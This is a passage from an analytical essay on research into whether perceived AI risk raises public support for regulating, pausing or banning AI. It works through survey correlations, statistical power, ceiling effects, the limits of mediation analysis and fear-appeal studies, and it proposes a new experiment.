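*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk was the average of these four ratings. Other questions measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced kinds of AI, such as systems smarter than humans.

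People who saw more risk were much more supportive of both slowing development (r = 0.60) and bans (r = 0.64). Some of this could reflect other differences between people, such as how much they trust the companies that build AI. The researchers therefore used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts support among people who are alike on the other factors. The table shows how many SDs higher support was for each additional SD of the factor on the left.

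| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. Age, income, politics and the three kinds of trust together explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% in support for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

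On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. It predicted support only among people with similar trust in companies and in AI. People who trust one of the three tend to trust the others. Someone who trusts all three has little reason to want restrictions, and less than someone who trusts the government but not the companies.

The first row of the table gives a slope, which is how much policy support rises for each unit of risk belief. On the original seven-point scales, people who scored one point higher on perceived risk scored about half a point higher on support for slowing AI.

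That slope is probably too steep to use as a forecast. Most of the questions asked people how far they agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise both scores. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and say their data can't show whether perceived risk causes support. The risk measure also mixes extinction with ordinary personal harm, so the slope isn't specific to catastrophe.

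### A much weaker link in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents placed AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.11.

Support also didn't rise steadily with perceived risk. After adjustment for country, age, education, trust and other factors, people on the risk side of the scale scored 0.63 points (about 0.4 SD) higher on support for regulation than people on the opportunity side. But people who chose the midpoint, "neither an opportunity nor a risk," scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Some people may have chosen the midpoint because they have no strong feelings about AI and don't much care whether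 anyone regulates it. Others may have chosen it because they see a great deal of both risk and opportunity, and the scale had no option for that.

Differences between countries weaken the overall correlation further. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also had the highest average support for regulating it.

The two surveys asked about different policies. Someone who thinks AI is wonderful can easily agree that it "requires regulation," perhaps to protect privacy or to keep the technology popular, but would find it harder to support a ban on its most advanced forms. We should therefore expect the same change in risk belief to shift support for a pause or a ban more than support for regulation in general.

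The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, a respondent might choose between a national safety rule written by governments and an international innovation rule written by firms. Because the features vary at random, researchers can average over thousands of choices to estimate how much each feature matters by itself. Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, which gives the 12-point preference for safety.

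People who saw AI as a risk had a substantially stronger preference for rules that put safety first than people who saw it as an opportunity did. The two groups differed much less on who should write the rules and at what level. If warnings shift opinion in the same way, they may persuade people that rules should put safety first without persuading them that a government agency should be in charge.

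The experiment randomized the proposals but not the respondents' fears, so it doesn't show whether those fears cause support for safety rules. People who already see AI as risky may want such rules for other reasons.

### The arithmetic of a small effect

We can estimate the effect of a warning on policy views with one multiplication:

expected policy shift = change in belief × slope of policy support on belief

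Suppose a warning raises the average estimate of the probability of human extinction by 6.8 percentage points, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. Suppose also, using invented figures, that support for a pause rises by 0.1 points on a rating scale for every 10 percentage points added to that estimate, and that the support ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.2. The expected shift is then 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.068 scale points, or about 0.06 SD.

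On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, 0.057 SD is nearly three percentage points. A campaigner would be happy with that from one article, but a typical experiment would miss it. The number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the expected shift in SD. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a shift of 0.057 SD, each group needs about 4,900 people. Because the formula squares *d*, halving the expected shift quadruples the number of people needed.

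We can also turn the formula around and ask what a given study could have detected. With groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest shift it has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each of four groups, enough to detect a shift as small as about 0.16 SD between any two. Comparing all 1,830 people in the three groups that read a forecast with the control group lowers that threshold to 0.13 SD. Even this comparison would detect a shift of 0.057 SD less than a quarter of the time.

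The next table replaces the invented slope with two from real surveys. The lower is 0.11, from Lundgren and Tallberg. It is a correlation, which equals the slope when both variables are measured in standard deviations. The higher is the 0.49 that Bullock and colleagues found for slowing AI. The last two columns give the number of people needed in each group.

| Rise in risk belief | Expected shift, low slope | Expected shift, high slope | People needed, low slope | People needed, high slope |
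|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 0.01 SD | 0.05 SD | 130,000 | 6,500 |
| 0.25 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.12 SD | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.25 SD | 5,200 | 260 |

If the low slope is right, almost none of the experiments on AI had a realistic chance of detecting the policy effect of a change in belief. If the high slope is right, an experiment with about a thousand people per group could detect that effect, but only if the message changed beliefs by at least 0.25 SD.

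Two experiments that shifted both risk beliefs and views on regulation suggest a slope somewhere in between. Views on regulation shifted about a quarter as many points as beliefs in the Georgia State experiment and about a fifth as many in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. The comparable figure from the AIMS survey is nearly a half. The experiments have the advantage of random assignment, but neither was mainly about catastrophe, and the articles may have changed policy views in ways other than by changing beliefs.

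The Oxford experiment's articles about catastrophe probably raised support for a regulator by at least 0.16 SD in that sample. At the high slope, this would take a rise in risk belief of about a third of an SD, which is plausible for a frightening article. At the low slope, it would take an implausible rise of nearly 1.5 SD. So either beliefs about catastrophe affect support more than the seven-country survey suggests, or the articles raised support partly by other means, or the small sample exaggerated the effect.

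Policy support may not rise in a straight line with perceived risk, although the reasoning above assumes it does. Someone might favor a pause as soon as they put the chance of extinction above 5%. Raising that person's estimate from 2% to 9% would lead them to support a pause, but raising it from 13% to 20% would change nothing. The same warning could then have a large effect on skeptics and none on people who were already alarmed.

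### What a null result can rule out

Suppose a study like Menon and Zhang's finds exactly the same policy support among people who read a forecast and people who didn't. Its 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 SD would rule out a shift of 0.2 SD, but not one of 0.057 SD.

Dividing the top of that interval by the change in belief gives the steepest slope compatible with the data. If the forecasts raised the relevant belief by 0.5 SD, the data would rule out slopes above about 0.18, including the slope found in the AIMS survey but not the one found in the seven-country survey. If the forecasts raised the belief by only 0.1 SD, the data would be compatible with slopes as high as 0.9, which is steeper than the slope in either survey.

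Concern rose modestly in Menon and Zhang's experiment, so their study was probably closer to the second case. Its null result is good evidence against a large effect of short forecasts on policy views, but weak evidence against a link between fear of job loss and demand for protection.

Finding no detectable effect on policy support is most informative when the message has changed beliefs a great deal. Researchers testing the link between risk belief and policy support should therefore pay as much attention to the strength of the message as to the sample size. Doubling the change in belief improves the power of the test as much as quadrupling the number of respondents, and is usually cheaper.

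### When nearly everyone already agrees

Support also can't rise much if it is already close to 100%. Recent polls show that this ceiling effect is a problem for some questions about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 American adults in September 2026, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026), so a warning could raise that figure by at most nine points.

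Support for particular measures varies much more. The table below draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It also includes AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, and an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

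| Measure | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies publish safety test results | 89% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Let the federal government block a risky system | 80% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Government should prioritize keeping AI under human control | about 80% | AP-NORC, October 2026 |
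| Pause development immediately until safety is proven | just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, instead of mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

The last two rows come from different questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between a ban and mandatory standards, and 66% chose the standards. Some of them might have supported a ban if it had been the only policy offered. A researcher can therefore create or remove a ceiling by changing the question.

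Questions that combine slowing and stopping are especially unhelpful because they miss people who move from wanting to slow AI to wanting to stop it. Nearly eight in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll favored one or the other, Claims Journal reports, so a warning seems to have little room to raise that figure. It could still move people from slowing to stopping, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September 2026 poll, finds that Americans want to slow development but don't want to stop it.

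How far a warning can raise support for a policy depends on how many people already support it. Suppose a warning persuades one in twenty of those who don't. If 90% already support the policy, support rises by half a percentage point, and an experiment would need about 55,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only 20% support it, support rises by four points, and the experiment would need about 1,700 people per group. In practice, the shift in the first case is probably even smaller, because the last 10% are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

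Researchers can get around part of the problem by asking how strongly people support a policy, because a warning could strengthen many people's support without changing the total in favor. In the Verasight poll, 89% of respondents wanted companies to publish safety test results, 55% strongly and 34% less strongly. Among people under 30, 47% were strongly in favor, compared with 63% of people aged 65 and over, so young adults' support had more room to strengthen.

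Risk beliefs and worry can have ceilings too. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought development was too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. A new experiment would start with a control group that is already worried, so showing participants the same article might change their beliefs less than it would have in 2023. The expected policy shift would then be smaller, even for a policy with plenty of room to gain support.

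### Ceilings explain only some of the null results

Ceiling effects, where support is already too high to rise much, are more a reason to design new experiments carefully than an explanation for old results. Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in 2023, so a ceiling would not have explained a warning's failure to raise it. The same is true of the bans in the AIMS survey, where support averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

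Support for retraining and financial assistance was 75% in Ladreit's experiment, which still left a fair amount of room for it to rise. If her three groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them could detect a shift of about 0.13 SD, or between five and six percentage points on a yes-or-no question with 75% support. To produce a shift that large, the article would have had to persuade about a fifth of the people who didn't support the policy, which is difficult for a short text but not impossible.

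The ChatGPT experiment gives another reason not to rely on ceiling effects as an explanation. Of the three social policies it tested, government training had the most support at the start, and its support also rose the most.

A ceiling effect limits only increases in support, so it can't explain why the Georgia State article on AI's benefits didn't measurably reduce the importance people placed on regulation.

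## Can mediation analysis show that risk beliefs cause policy support?

Mediation analysis alone can't show that risk beliefs cause policy support. An experiment can show that a warning made people more afraid of AI and more supportive of a regulator. To conclude from mediation analysis that the fear caused the support, researchers have to assume that nothing else links the two. That assumption is usually doubtful, because they randomly assign the warning but not the fear. Better designs exist, but they need more people and more carefully written messages than most experiments on AI have had.

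### The standard method

Suppose the treatment is a warning about AI, the mediator is fear, and the outcome is support for a regulator. The standard method uses two regressions:

fear = constant + *a* × warning + error

support = constant + *d* × warning + *b* × fear + error

"Warning" is 1 for people who read the article and 0 for the control group. The first regression gives *a*, the amount by which the article raises fear. The second gives *b*, which is how much more supportive people are for each extra unit of fear, compared with others in the same group. Their product, *a* × *b*, is the indirect effect. The remaining coefficient, *d*, is the direct effect, which Chetty and Imai (2025) define in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* as the treatment's effect when the mediator stays constant. The total effect, *d* + *a* × *b*, is the difference in support between the two groups.

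*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines the indirect effect for one person who has read the warning as the difference between two levels of support. The first is the support they express now. The second is the support they would express if they had read the same warning but were only as afraid as they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the second level, so the method estimates it from other people who read the warning and were less afraid. This works only if those people are otherwise similar.

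### How a zero effect can hide two routes

A popular procedure from the 1980s required a significant total effect before researchers looked for an indirect effect. Imai and colleagues show that this requirement is unnecessary, because a message can affect an outcome by two routes whose effects cancel out.

In an invented example, an article about AI catastrophe raises fear by 0.5 SD, and each SD of fear raises support for a regulator by 0.2 SD. But the article also makes the problem look hopeless. It lowers perceived efficacy by 0.4 SD, and each SD of perceived efficacy raises support by 0.25 SD.

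| Route | Change in the mediator | Effect of the mediator on support | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +0.5 SD | 0.20 | +0.10 SD |
| Perceived efficacy | −0.4 SD | 0.25 | −0.10 SD |
| Both together | | | 0.00 SD |

If the article has no other effects, average support doesn't change. But fear still raises support, and a version of the article that didn't change perceived efficacy would raise support by 0.10 SD, or about five percentage points on a question that splits the public evenly. A campaigner who saw only the average effect of zero would give up on warnings instead of improving the second half of the article.

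In the Oxford experiment, fear and perceived efficacy both predicted support for a regulator, which fits this explanation. But the two routes may not be separate. Fear may itself lower perceived efficacy if frightened readers decide that no regulator could cope. If fear caused the whole fall in perceived efficacy in the example, its overall effect on support is zero, and it may be impossible to rewrite the article to be just as frightening but less hopeless.

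Imai and colleagues caution that standard mediation analysis is unreliable when the warning changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the mediator is perceived efficacy, fear would be such a variable. Adding fear to the regression fixes the problem only with a further assumption, such as that the warning's direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator.

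### Chance assigns the warning but not the fear

Random assignment makes the estimate of *a*, the article's effect on perceived risk, trustworthy, but it doesn't do the same for *b*, the effect of perceived risk on policy support. People who read the same article still differ in how afraid they are, and those differences were not randomly assigned. Someone who distrusts technology, for instance, may be both more afraid of AI and more inclined to favor rules for any new product.

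Suppose each SD of distrust adds 0.4 SD to fear and 0.4 SD to support for a regulator, while fear has no effect on support. If the researchers didn't measure distrust, the second regression will still give a slope on fear of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the warning raises fear by 0.5 SD, they will calculate an indirect effect of 0.08 SD, although the true indirect effect is zero.

A second error follows from the first. The warning in this example has no effect on support, and random assignment lets the researchers estimate that total effect correctly, apart from noise. But the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total, so an estimated indirect effect of +0.08 SD implies an estimated direct effect of −0.08 SD. The researchers would seem to have found that the warning raised support through fear and lowered it by some other route, and they might report a hidden backlash against alarmism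 when there was none.

If warnings increased policy support through fear but reduced it in some other way, that would explain why they raise fear without raising support. But the standard method will also show these opposing effects when fear has no effect on support and the researchers have left out a trait such as distrust. In the job-loss experiments, concern about unemployment rose and policy support didn't. A mediation analysis of those data could easily show that concern raised support while something else lowered it, but we would have little reason to believe that result.

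Mediation analysis relies on a two-part assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. First, the warning must be as good as randomly assigned, which a properly run experiment guarantees. Second, among people in the same experimental group with the same measured background, the level of fear must also be as good as randomly assigned. No amount of data from the experiment can test the second part.

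Their main example comes from a 1997 study in which 136 students watched one of two local news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report rated public order 0.67 points more important and were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan, although the difference in tolerance wasn't statistically significant. Concern for order may have reduced tolerance, but an analysis that leaves out ideology could hide part of that effect, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some instances, are more sympathetic to groups like the Klan.

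Something similar could happen with AI. Republicans in the Oxford data saw more risk but supported regulation less, so an analysis that ignored party would tend to understate how much risk beliefs matter. Critics of mediation analysis usually worry about inflated results, and ignoring distrust of technology probably does inflate them, but we can't assume that the error is always in that direction.

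### Other ways to get the wrong mediator

An article often angers the same readers it frightens. If anger raises support but the survey asks only about fear, the analysis will attribute the increase to fear. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that this problem affects virtually every published mediation analysis. It adds that the outcome may have changed the mediator. For example, a person who has decided that AI needs a regulator may then describe AI as dangerous to justify the decision.

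Measuring a mediator poorly also makes its indirect effect look smaller. If 40% of the variation in people's fear ratings is random noise, an indirect effect of 0.10 SD will look like one of about 0.06 SD. The missing 0.04 SD will appear in the direct effect, or in the indirect effect of a better-measured mediator that is correlated with fear. A survey with one question about fear and six about trust could make trust look important mainly because it measured trust more precisely.

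Mediation results also tend to look more certain than they are. In an experiment with 300 people per group, about the size of the Oxford one, a total effect of 0.10 SD would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.26 SD, which includes zero. But if the warning raised fear by 0.5 SD and the slope of support on fear, *b*, were 0.2, the indirect effect would also be 0.10 SD, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.15 SD. The extra precision comes from *b*, which the researchers estimate from differences in fear among all 600 people, and those differences weren't randomized. A small study can therefore report a highly significant indirect effect of a warning on policy support without showing that the warning raised support.

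Statisticians already know about these problems. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, complain that researchers have largely ignored decades of criticism, and that leading journals in social and personality psychology rarely publish an issue without a mediation analysis. (This is a different Bullock from the one who led the AIMS study.) Bullock, Green and Ha raised many of the same objections in 2010.

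### What the alternatives cost

The easiest remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to correlate with both risk beliefs and policy support to explain away the result. For a slope of 0.2 between fear and support, a trait that correlated at about 0.45 with both would be enough, even if fear had no effect on support. General distrust of technology might come close to that. Explaining away the AIMS slope of 0.49 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI would take a trait that correlated at about 0.7 with both, after adjustment for trust, politics and the other measured factors. A single overlooked trait is unlikely to correlate that strongly with both, so distrust of technology alone probably doesn't explain the AIMS result, though reverse causation could still explain at least part of it.

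Researchers can do better by changing the mediator in a separate experiment. One experiment would measure how much a warning raises fear, and another would change fear in some other way and measure the effect on support. But researchers can't change fear of AI directly. A gloomy film clip might frighten people without making them afraid of AI, and a story about a specific AI disaster would have all the same problems as the original article.

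Even if both experiments work perfectly, multiplying their average effects can also give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose the warning raises fear by 1 SD in half the population and has no effect on the other half, and that fear affects policy views only in that other half, with a slope of 0.4. The average rise in fear is 0.5 SD and the average slope is 0.2, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.10 SD. The true indirect effect is zero, because the warning frightens only people whose fear doesn't affect their policy views. This is plausible for AI. Readers who have never thought about the subject may be easy to frighten but have no settled idea of what government should do, while people with strong views on regulation may have made up their minds about the danger years ago.

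Researchers can also try to hold the belief constant by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group reads a warning and a second doesn't. The other two groups do the same, but also learn that a panel of forecasters puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If everyone in those two groups accepts the 10%, the warning can't raise their support by changing how likely they think a catastrophe is.

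Suppose the warning raises support for a pause by six percentage points without the forecast and by two points with it. The four-point difference depends in some way on what people believe about the probability of catastrophe, but this design can't show how. The warning may raise support by making catastrophe seem more likely, or it may be more persuasive to people who already hold certain estimates. People may also disregard the forecast, which would make the role of the belief look smaller than it is. Or they may take the forecast as a sign that serious people are studying the problem, and change their support for that reason.

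The design also requires a large sample. On a question that splits the public evenly, a researcher would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point effect. Detecting the four-point difference between the two effects would take about 4,900 people in each of four groups, nearly 20,000 in all.

Bullock and Green recommend what they call implicit mediation analysis. Researchers test several versions of the message, each with different ingredients, and see which versions work, instead of measuring a mediator and putting it into a regression. The Oxford experiment roughly followed this approach. A more precise version would use several articles of each type that differ only in one ingredient, such as a paragraph on whether regulation can work.

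### Using the message as an instrument

Economists often estimate a causal slope using an instrument, which here is the warning. If the warning affects support only by changing risk beliefs, then dividing its effect on support by its effect on beliefs gives the causal slope, without assuming that beliefs are as good as random. The comparisons of points in the Georgia State and environmental experiments, which suggested slopes of about a quarter and a fifth, amount to this calculation.

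This division gives the wrong slope if the message also affects support in other ways. In the invented example with fear and perceived efficacy, dividing the warning's total effect on support (zero) by its effect on fear (0.5) gives a slope of zero, although the true slope for fear is 0.2. An article that praised a proposed regulator while mentioning a few risks would raise support a lot and risk beliefs a little, so the division would greatly overstate the effect of risk beliefs.

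Imai and colleagues also object that the shortcut assumes there is no direct effect, when researchers often want to find out whether there is one. The assumption is hard to defend for AI warnings, because the experiments have found changes in credibility, hope and perceived efficacy as well as in perceived risk.

### The gateway belief model

The best-known attempt to trace such a chain is the gateway belief model from climate research, which describes, in the words of PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, "how people use cues about expert agreement to form opinions". In the model, perceived agreement is the gateway. Learning that nearly all climate scientists agree makes people more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. Those beliefs and worries then raise support for public action.

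The first step is well established. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, found that a single message about expert agreement raises people's estimates of that agreement. Participants may just be repeating a number they saw a minute earlier, but *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* finds that the messages reduce misperceptions even when every answer at or near 97% is attributed to memory or a wish to please the researchers.

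Većkalov and colleagues (2024) examined the later steps in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had an unusually large sample of 10,527 people. Before seeing any message, participants estimated on average that 85% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. One group then read that the figure is 97%, while the control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. The table shows how the two groups differed afterward.

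| Outcome | Effect of the message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among climate scientists | +0.47 SD | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are causing climate change | +0.10 SD | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +0.06 SD | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.05 SD | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | +0.02 SD | −0.03 to 0.08 |

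The effect shrinks at each step and is close to zero in the last row. That result is still consistent with beliefs about climate change affecting policy views, because the expected effect on support is very small. If each SD of belief raises support by half an SD, about the slope that the AIMS survey found for AI, a rise of 0.10 SD in belief should raise support by 0.05 SD, which is well inside the interval. With roughly 3,500 people in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

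Većkalov and colleagues describe their evidence against an effect on support as weak. They calculated that the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had a small positive one. The question also asked only whether society should do more or less to reduce climate change, so the result concerns general demand for action, not support for a carbon tax or any other specific measure.

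A third group read the 97% figure and also learned that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The second figure had no further effect on belief, worry or support. People already estimated it at about 84%, so they learned little from it. Campaigners who want to add urgency to a message should probably check whether their audience already knows the information they plan to add.

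The results fit the model, but Većkalov and colleagues say their experiment doesn't test its indirect routes, because they didn't measure all the relevant beliefs before people saw the message. Measuring them earlier would have let the researchers compare changes within the same person, which removes the influence of stable traits such as ideology. That wouldn't rule out every other explanation, since people whose worry rises most in response to a message may also be the most ready to change their minds about policy.

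The consensus message is not a clean instrument either. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 people, examines how such messages also change people's views of climate scientists. If hearing about agreement makes scientists seem more credible, people may give more weight to everything else they have heard from scientists, including their policy advice. A mediation analysis would then attribute to perceived agreement an effect that is partly due to trust.

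### The gateway model applied to AI

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook applied the model to AI in two preregistered experiments, reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Messages about scientific consensus raised perceived agreement. Perceived agreement was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

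This is the closest existing test of a full chain from a message about AI to an attitude toward it, but it provides little evidence about regulation because it measured favorable beliefs and support for research. A person could become more hopeful about AI, more willing to fund it and less willing to pause it. In the Oxford experiment, people who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less.

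The chain also relies on the doubtful assumption more than once. The researchers randomly assigned only the message, not perceived agreement, favorable beliefs or hope. A general enthusiasm for science could raise all three along with support for research. Preregistration protects against choosing the analysis after seeing the data, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause like this.

They found that the path through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and the path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted it. If the same is true of warnings, an average slope for the whole public will hide these differences. Experiments on risk beliefs should therefore deliberately vary perceived efficacy.

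The climate message itself will be hard to copy for AI, because experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can't honestly tell participants that 97% of experts expect one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Because experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, researchers could truthfully tell one group that a named expert puts it at 2%, and tell another group that a different expert with similar credentials puts it at 20%. The rest of the two texts would be identical, including the description of the catastrophe. Both groups would spend a minute thinking about disaster, and neither would read anything about regulators' competence. A difference in support for a pause would then be much more likely to come from the estimate.

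To reduce the influence of any one expert, the researchers should use several at each end and vary which one people read about. They should also ask how credible the expert seemed, because if readers dismiss the 20% figure as alarmist, the two texts differ in credibility as well as in the size of the risk. A third group could read an estimate of 10%, which would help show whether support rises steadily with perceived risk or jumps once the risk passes some threshold.

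A second coin toss would decide whether each person also reads about a case in which regulation made a dangerous technology safer. If risk beliefs matter mainly to people who think rules can work, the difference in support between the 2% and 20% groups should be larger among those who read about that case. The survey would need to ask about a regulator and a pause separately, because confidence in regulation may raise support for a regulator but lower support for a pause.

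Half the participants should answer the policy questions before the risk questions. Someone who has just rated AI as extremely dangerous may feel obliged to support a pause to stay consistent, which would create the link the researchers are looking for.

The study would need a large but feasible sample. Suppose the higher estimate raises risk beliefs by 0.3 SD relative to the lower one, and the researchers want to detect any slope of at least 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the expected difference in support is 0.06 SD, and detecting it would take about 4,400 people per estimate, or 8,700 for the two main groups. Battiston and colleagues surveyed more people than that. Testing whether the success story changes the slope would take a much larger sample, about 35,000 people if the story changed the difference in support by 0.06 SD.

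If the 20% estimate raised risk beliefs by 0.3 SD and the confidence interval for its effect on support lay entirely within 0.06 SD of zero, that would be convincing evidence that beliefs about the probability of catastrophe have little immediate effect on support for a pause.

Job loss needs its own version, because the insurance theory depends on people's beliefs about their own jobs. Researchers could give people who do the same kind of work either a low or a high published forecast of job losses in their occupation, then ask about their support for unemployment benefits, retraining and limits on automation. They should also ask whether people expect to leave the occupation before the forecast comes true, since those who do would have no personal use for the insurance.

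## Why might people who see more danger not want more regulation?

People can become more worried about AI and still see no reason to support a particular law. They may doubt that it would work, distrust the government that would run it, or think it costs too much. Their views on regulation may come from their values or their party, so new facts about the danger change those views little. They may also think the danger is too far off to deal with now, or not see how the law relates to it.

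Small samples and near-universal support explain some of the null results, but probably not all. Few experiments on AI have tested the other explanations, so most of the evidence comes from research on health, inequality, climate change and immigration.

### Why the gap may not be a puzzle

Suppose a household thinks there is a 4% chance that someone will use AI to cause a severe pandemic, which would cost the household $200,000. It expects a pause in AI development to cost it $2,000 through slower growth and delayed medicines. It also expects the pause to remove only a tenth of the risk, because developers in other countries would carry on. A policy is worth its cost to this household if

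*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *e* is the share of the risk that the policy removes, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the cost of the policy. Now suppose a warning doubles the household's estimate of the risk to 8%.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit before the warning | Benefit after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $2,000 | 10% | $800 | $1,600 |
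| Mandatory safety tests | $100 | 5% | $400 | $800 |

The household opposes the pause and supports the tests both before and after the warning, even though its estimate of the chance of a pandemic has doubled. That is not irrational. The pause would be worth the cost only if the household put the chance of a pandemic above 10%.

Information about the policy could persuade the household even though the warning did not. If the household learned that a pause would remove 30% of the risk, the benefit would be $2,400 and the household would support the pause, even if it still put the risk at the original 4%.

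A warning could even make some people more opposed to regulation. Someone who thinks a pause would let less careful developers take the lead believes that *e* is negative, so the more dangerous AI seems, the worse a pause looks.

This defense works better for individuals than for averages. Households have different estimates, and a household whose estimate rose from 6% to 12% would switch to supporting the pause. So average support should rise a little, unless very few people are near their threshold.

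This explanation also works less well for extinction. If the household values its members' lives at $25 million in total, a pause that removes a tenth of the risk is worth more than $2,000 if the chance of extinction exceeds 0.08%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and still opposes the pause because of its cost must either think it would remove less than about one six-hundredth of the risk, reject this kind of arithmetic for small chances of enormous losses, or not really believe the 5% figure.

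### Doubt that regulation would work

Psychologists have long studied why frightening messages about smoking or disease sometimes fail. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed an explanation called the extended parallel process model. In this model, people ignore the message unless they think the threat is serious and applies to them. Those who think so then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they are confident of both, they take the action to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

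Applied to AI, the model predicts that a warning will raise support for a regulator mainly among people who think a regulator could cope.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples totaling 27,372 people, mostly from experiments on health. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behavior toward the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations (SD). The effect was 0.43 SD when the message assured people that the action would work or that they could do it, and 0.21 SD without either assurance.

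Frightening messages worked on average even without any assurance, contrary to the most pessimistic predictions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behavior or audience for which fear reliably backfired. Very frightening messages were about as effective as moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

In a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated statements that an action works from statements that people are able to do it. Frightening messages changed intentions and behavior by 0.35 SD when they included a statement that the action works, compared with 0.18 SD when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the action made almost no difference. This gives some support to the doubt explanation, because supporting a regulator in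 a survey doesn't require people to do anything difficult.

But in the same analysis, casting doubt on the action did not detectably weaken a message's effect. Messages that described the action as ineffective had an effect of 0.23 SD, slightly larger than the effect of messages that didn't mention whether it worked. If doubt were the main obstacle, we would expect those messages to have a smaller effect.

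Most of these comparisons are also between experiments that differed in topic and audience, as well as in what they told people about the action. There is little direct evidence. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of assurance independently, a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux. In that study, fear worked best when the message contained neither assurance, according to the figures in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. With only 40 women in each comparison, this could easily be due to chance.

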